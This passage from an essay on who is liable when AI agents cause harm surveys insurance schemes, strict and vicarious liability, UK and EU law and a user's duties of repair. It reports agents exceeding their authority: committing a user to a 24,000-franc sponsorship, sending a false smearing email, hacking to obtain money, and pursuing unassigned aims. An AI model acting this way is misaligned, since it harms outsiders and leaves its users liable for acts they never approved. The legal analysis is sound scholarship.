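Users who travel more impose more risk, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest partly basing the charge on distance. If the average user in the example travels 10,000 kilometres a year, the charge is 0.02 pence per kilometre, and someone who travels 30,000 pays £6. The scheme covers a car only if its user has maintained and updated it and has not tampered with it.

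AI agents fit this scheme less well, because their users impose very different risks. In the earlier example, Ana's agent caused £2 of expected harm per task and Ben's caused £400. If half of all users were like Ana and half like Ben, an equal charge would be £201 per task. Ana would pay about a hundred times the harm expected from her agent, and Ben would have no reason to change his. A fair pool would have to base each user's charge on the agent's record and what the user allows it to do.

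### Strict and vicarious liability

Under strict liability, a person must pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords applied it to a mill owner whose reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under vicarious liability, a person must pay for someone else's wrong, because of the relationship between them. The usual example is an employer whose van driver carelessly knocks someone down while making deliveries.

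One moral reason for both is that whoever gains from a risky activity should bear its costs, instead of leaving them to people who gain nothing. The taxi passenger benefited from her ride, but the company benefited from millions of rides. If the company pays for the injuries and adds a few pence to each fare, every passenger contributes a little, so making the company pay already pools the cost.

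Another reason is that users decide how much to delegate. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a rule against carelessness gives people a reason to be careful, whereas strict liability also gives them a reason to do the risky thing less often. But Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe an argument for putting strict liability on providers, because the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Users often can't tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect, and may be unable to fix one they find.

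Ability to pay is a weaker reason. A rich passer-by could also afford the pedestrian's bills, but nobody thinks the passer-by owes anything. At most, ability to pay helps to choose who should pay among those already connected to the harm, and it favours charging companies and insurers over private users.

Solicitors Journal reports a comparison between AI and animals. In common-law countries, the keeper of a domestic animal is typically liable only if the keeper was at fault or knew that the animal was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless. A predictable tool would resemble the domestic animal, and an agent with broad powers to act in the world would be closer to the wild one. Users therefore have some control over which category their AI falls into, since they can choose whether to give it access to email, bank accounts and a browser.

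In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law, published a non-binding statement on civil liability for AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce says that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because an AI is not a legal person and so can't commit the wrong for which someone else would pay. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

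### The user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created the legal category of "user-in-charge" for someone in an authorised self-driving car who is in a position to take control but is not controlling it. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way it drives. The immunity also covers an offence just after the person takes over, if it results from something the car did and the person is driving as carefully as a competent driver would.

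The immunity ends if the car issues a demand to take over and the user doesn't do so in the time allowed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a similar duty, since a timely warning lets people intervene without watching the road for hours. The immunity also doesn't cover tampering, unpaid tolls or the user's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still commit an offence. For most other purposes the user counts as the driver, but the Act prevents courts from attributing the car's behaviour to a user who did not cause it.

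These provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, because ministers have to bring them into force separately. They also deal with offences, not compensation. According to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, an earlier Act of 2018 gave insurers the job of compensating the victims of automated vehicles.

The taxi passenger would not be a user-in-charge, because she cannot take control. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a licensed operator must oversee any vehicle that carries only passengers or freight. So if her ride took place in Britain under the new system, the pedestrian would seek compensation from the insurer, prosecutors would consider charges against the companies, and the passenger would owe neither a fine nor damages.

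### Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

No comparable statute covers people who use AI agents, and American scholars have asked whether the law of agency could apply instead. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the standard definition of agency as a consensual relationship in which one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, with the power to change their legal position. People who delegate in this way are bound by their agents' authorized acts, even if they dislike the result.

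An AI agent fits the legal description of an agent only superficially. Gabison and Xian note that agency requires both sides to agree, and a language model can't consent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, adds that an agent is legally expected to be loyal to one person, while an AI agent follows rules from its trainers, host and developer as well as its user. The law also controls human agents through the threat of losing money, licences and reputation, none of which an AI agent has. Desai and Riedl conclude that agency law is more useful for identifying harms to prevent, many of them through software design, than as rules to apply directly to AI.

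Parts of the law still fit the user's own conduct. American courts can hold people liable for negligent selection, which means choosing an agent without reasonable care, and for negligent supervision. Ben could commit both by picking the riskier agent and then not reading its emails. But a careful user would not be liable under either rule.

### Yao's proposal

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes deciding who is liable by looking at how the user and the AI divided the planning. The proposal compares each arrangement with one between humans:

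| Arrangement | What happens | Closest comparison | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user controls each step | A product | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning | The user sets the goal and the agent picks the means | An independent contractor | The developer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer |

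Joint planning can also lead the user into error, as when lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Liability then depends on what the lawyers could have checked and whether ChatGPT had presented the decisions as real.

Yao's main example of a user who sets the goal is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao counts this as joint planning, even though Heyneman never authorised the sponsorship, because it was a means to his goal. By the same reasoning, the smear in the rental case and the hacking in the money case are joint planning. If Henry Brown had asked for nothing and the system had started pursuing money on its own, that would be drift.

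Yao wants courts to read the log of instructions and actions to find the step where things went wrong, and to ask whether the agent sought confirmation before doing anything irreversible or harmful to outsiders. Insurers could use the same records to set premiums, which would help them charge Ana and Ben fairly.

An awkward consequence of the contractor comparison is that a user could reduce his liability by giving a vaguer instruction, since people who hire a contractor are less likely to be liable if they leave the methods to the contractor. Participants in the die-roll experiments cheated most when they only had to set a vague goal. Yao reduces this problem by letting courts assign part of the fault to users who knowingly grant sweeping powers. Unlike a human contractor, a program can't be sued, so excusing the user is fair to the victim only if the developer actually pays.

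### What courts and legislatures have decided

Yao reports that a California law approved in October 2025, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law doesn't settle how these parties should divide the cost.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes developers strictly liable for defective software, as manufacturers are for defective physical goods. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a rival applicant who lost out on a flat. According to Whittaker, English product liability probably doesn't cover pure software.

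Courts have said very little about harm by AI agents, and in August 2026 Solicitors Journal found no case directly about it. Whittaker's summary of the English statement suggests that a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

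A private user can be liable without having been careless, for example in libel. The rival in the rental case could sue, and under English law a publisher can generally be liable for libel without knowing that the statement was false. The man might therefore have to pay damages for an email he neither wrote nor read. It isn't certain that he would count as its publisher. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *New tech old law part 2* that who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement depends heavily on the facts.

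The hardest case is an unforeseeable harm that happens even though everyone took proper care. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's digital regulator, leaves open who should bear the loss. Under a rule that requires fault, the victim bears all of it. That seems worse than spreading the loss over the people who use and sell agents, since only the victim neither chose the risk nor gained from it.

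### Duties that remain without blame

Money is only part of what a victim needs, and a user can often provide things that an insurer can't. None of the duties in this table depends on the user having done wrong:

| Duty | Car case | Rental case | Money case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Use the taxi's stop or help button | Cut off the agent's access to email | Cut off the system's access to the internet |
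| Tell people | Call an ambulance | Write to the landlord and the rival | Tell the bank |
| Undo the harm | Give first aid, if she can | Withdraw the claim about unpaid rent | Help to trace the money |
| Return the gain | Impossible | Give back the rival's fair chance | Return what reached his account |
| Explain and apologise | Describe what she saw | Show the rival the instruction and the email | Hand over the system's records |

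These duties have different grounds. The passenger should call an ambulance because someone needs help and she can easily provide it, which is the same reason any passer-by would have. The man should correct the email because it went out in his name and his correction will therefore carry more weight than anyone else's. Brown should return the money because it belongs to other people.

Returning the gain is the hardest duty to measure in the rental case. Suppose the flat is worth £2,000 more to each applicant than the next best one, and each had an even chance of getting it. Each chance was worth £1,000, and the lie transferred the rival's chance to the man. If the landlord has not yet signed a lease, the man can ask for a fresh decision between the two of them, which gives the rival back the chance itself. Once the lease is signed, moving out would cost the man £2,000, twice what he gained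 from the lie. Offering the rival £1,000 would be closer to what he owes, although the developer may have a stronger duty to pay it.

Brown must return whatever stolen money he still has. If he innocently spent £1,000 of it on a holiday he would not otherwise have taken, he has a reasonable case for not repaying that amount. English law recognises a similar defence, called change of position, for people who receive money they were not entitled to and spend it in good faith. He may also fear that reporting the robbery will get him arrested, which is a good reason to ring a lawyer first, but not to leave the system running in the meantime.

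A blameless user can't honestly apologise for doing wrong, but she can say she is sorry about what happened and explain her part in it. MJ Rathbun's operator did neither very well. The apology began with "if", and the operator deleted the records that might have explained the attack. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, which may reassure users who worry that apologising will count against them in court.

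### Outsiders who never find out

The duty to tell people matters most when they have no other way of finding out. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked at what 63 public documents about agents reveal of the systems they describe. The documents included 46 research papers, with technical guides, engineering notes and governance frameworks among the rest. A feature counted as clearly present only if the document explained it well enough for a reader to recognise what it did:

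| Feature | Documents that clearly described it |
|---|---|
| The tools an agent uses | 40 of 63 |
| Records of what it did | 37 of 63 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 of 63 |
| A check before an important action | 6 of 63 |
| A way to reverse or repair an action | 2 of 63 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 of 63 |

Nearly half the documents acknowledged that agents affect outsiders, but hardly any explained what an outsider could do about it. The only one that clearly described a way to challenge an action was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a person who gets no notice and no reference number for the action can't find the right place to complain.

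The audit did not test products, so some systems may have safeguards that their documents don't mention. One person did most of the classifying, and the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail. Even so, a company would have little reason to hide a complaints procedure from the people meant to use it.

This makes the user's duty to tell more demanding. The man in the rental case may be the only person who can see the email and recognise that it is false. If he says nothing, his rival may go on losing flats without knowing why. A user who finds that an agent has harmed a stranger should therefore make a reasonable effort to reach that person, for example through the gym that runs the waitlist, rather than assume the developer will.

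### The user's claims against the developer

The user may also have been wronged. Heyneman ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend Davos after the organisers threatened to bar him. A user who has to compensate a third party has a similar complaint. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, an organisation liable for harm from a defective AI tool may be able to recover part of the cost from the developer. If a court ordered the man to pay his rival £6,000 and held the developer two-thirds responsible, he could recover £4,000.

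The user's carelessness can reduce what he recovers. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect courts to consider whether he was a business or a private person and how far he checked the AI's output. The contract may also limit his claim. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can cap their liability, require arbitration, and ask users to approve actions afterwards so that the harm looks like the user's own decision. The IMDA group expects that consumers, who can't negotiate these terms, may end up accepting most of the risk.

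The user also suffers harm that isn't financial. When Catherine Michael used a nurse and a small boy to poison her baby, she wronged them as well as the baby, because she made them part of a killing. A developer who carelessly releases a dangerous agent does something similar, though less wicked. The agent's users may find that they have helped to rob a bank or ruin a stranger's chances, which they would never have agreed to do.

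English law has occasionally compensated people for this. In *Dooley v Cammell Laird* (1951), a crane's rope snapped and its load fell into a ship's hold where men were working. Nobody was hurt, but the crane driver, who was not at fault, became ill from the shock of thinking he had injured or killed his workmates, and he won damages. Judges later described such claimants as people whom someone else's negligence had made the involuntary cause of another person's death or injury, or had led to believe they were.

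The taxi passenger might have a claim of this kind if the company was negligent and the crash made her ill. The man in the rental case would not, since being ashamed of an email is not an illness and nobody was in physical danger. Morally, though, he can fairly expect the developer to give him the agent's full records, help him repair the damage, and warn other users before their agents do the same thing.
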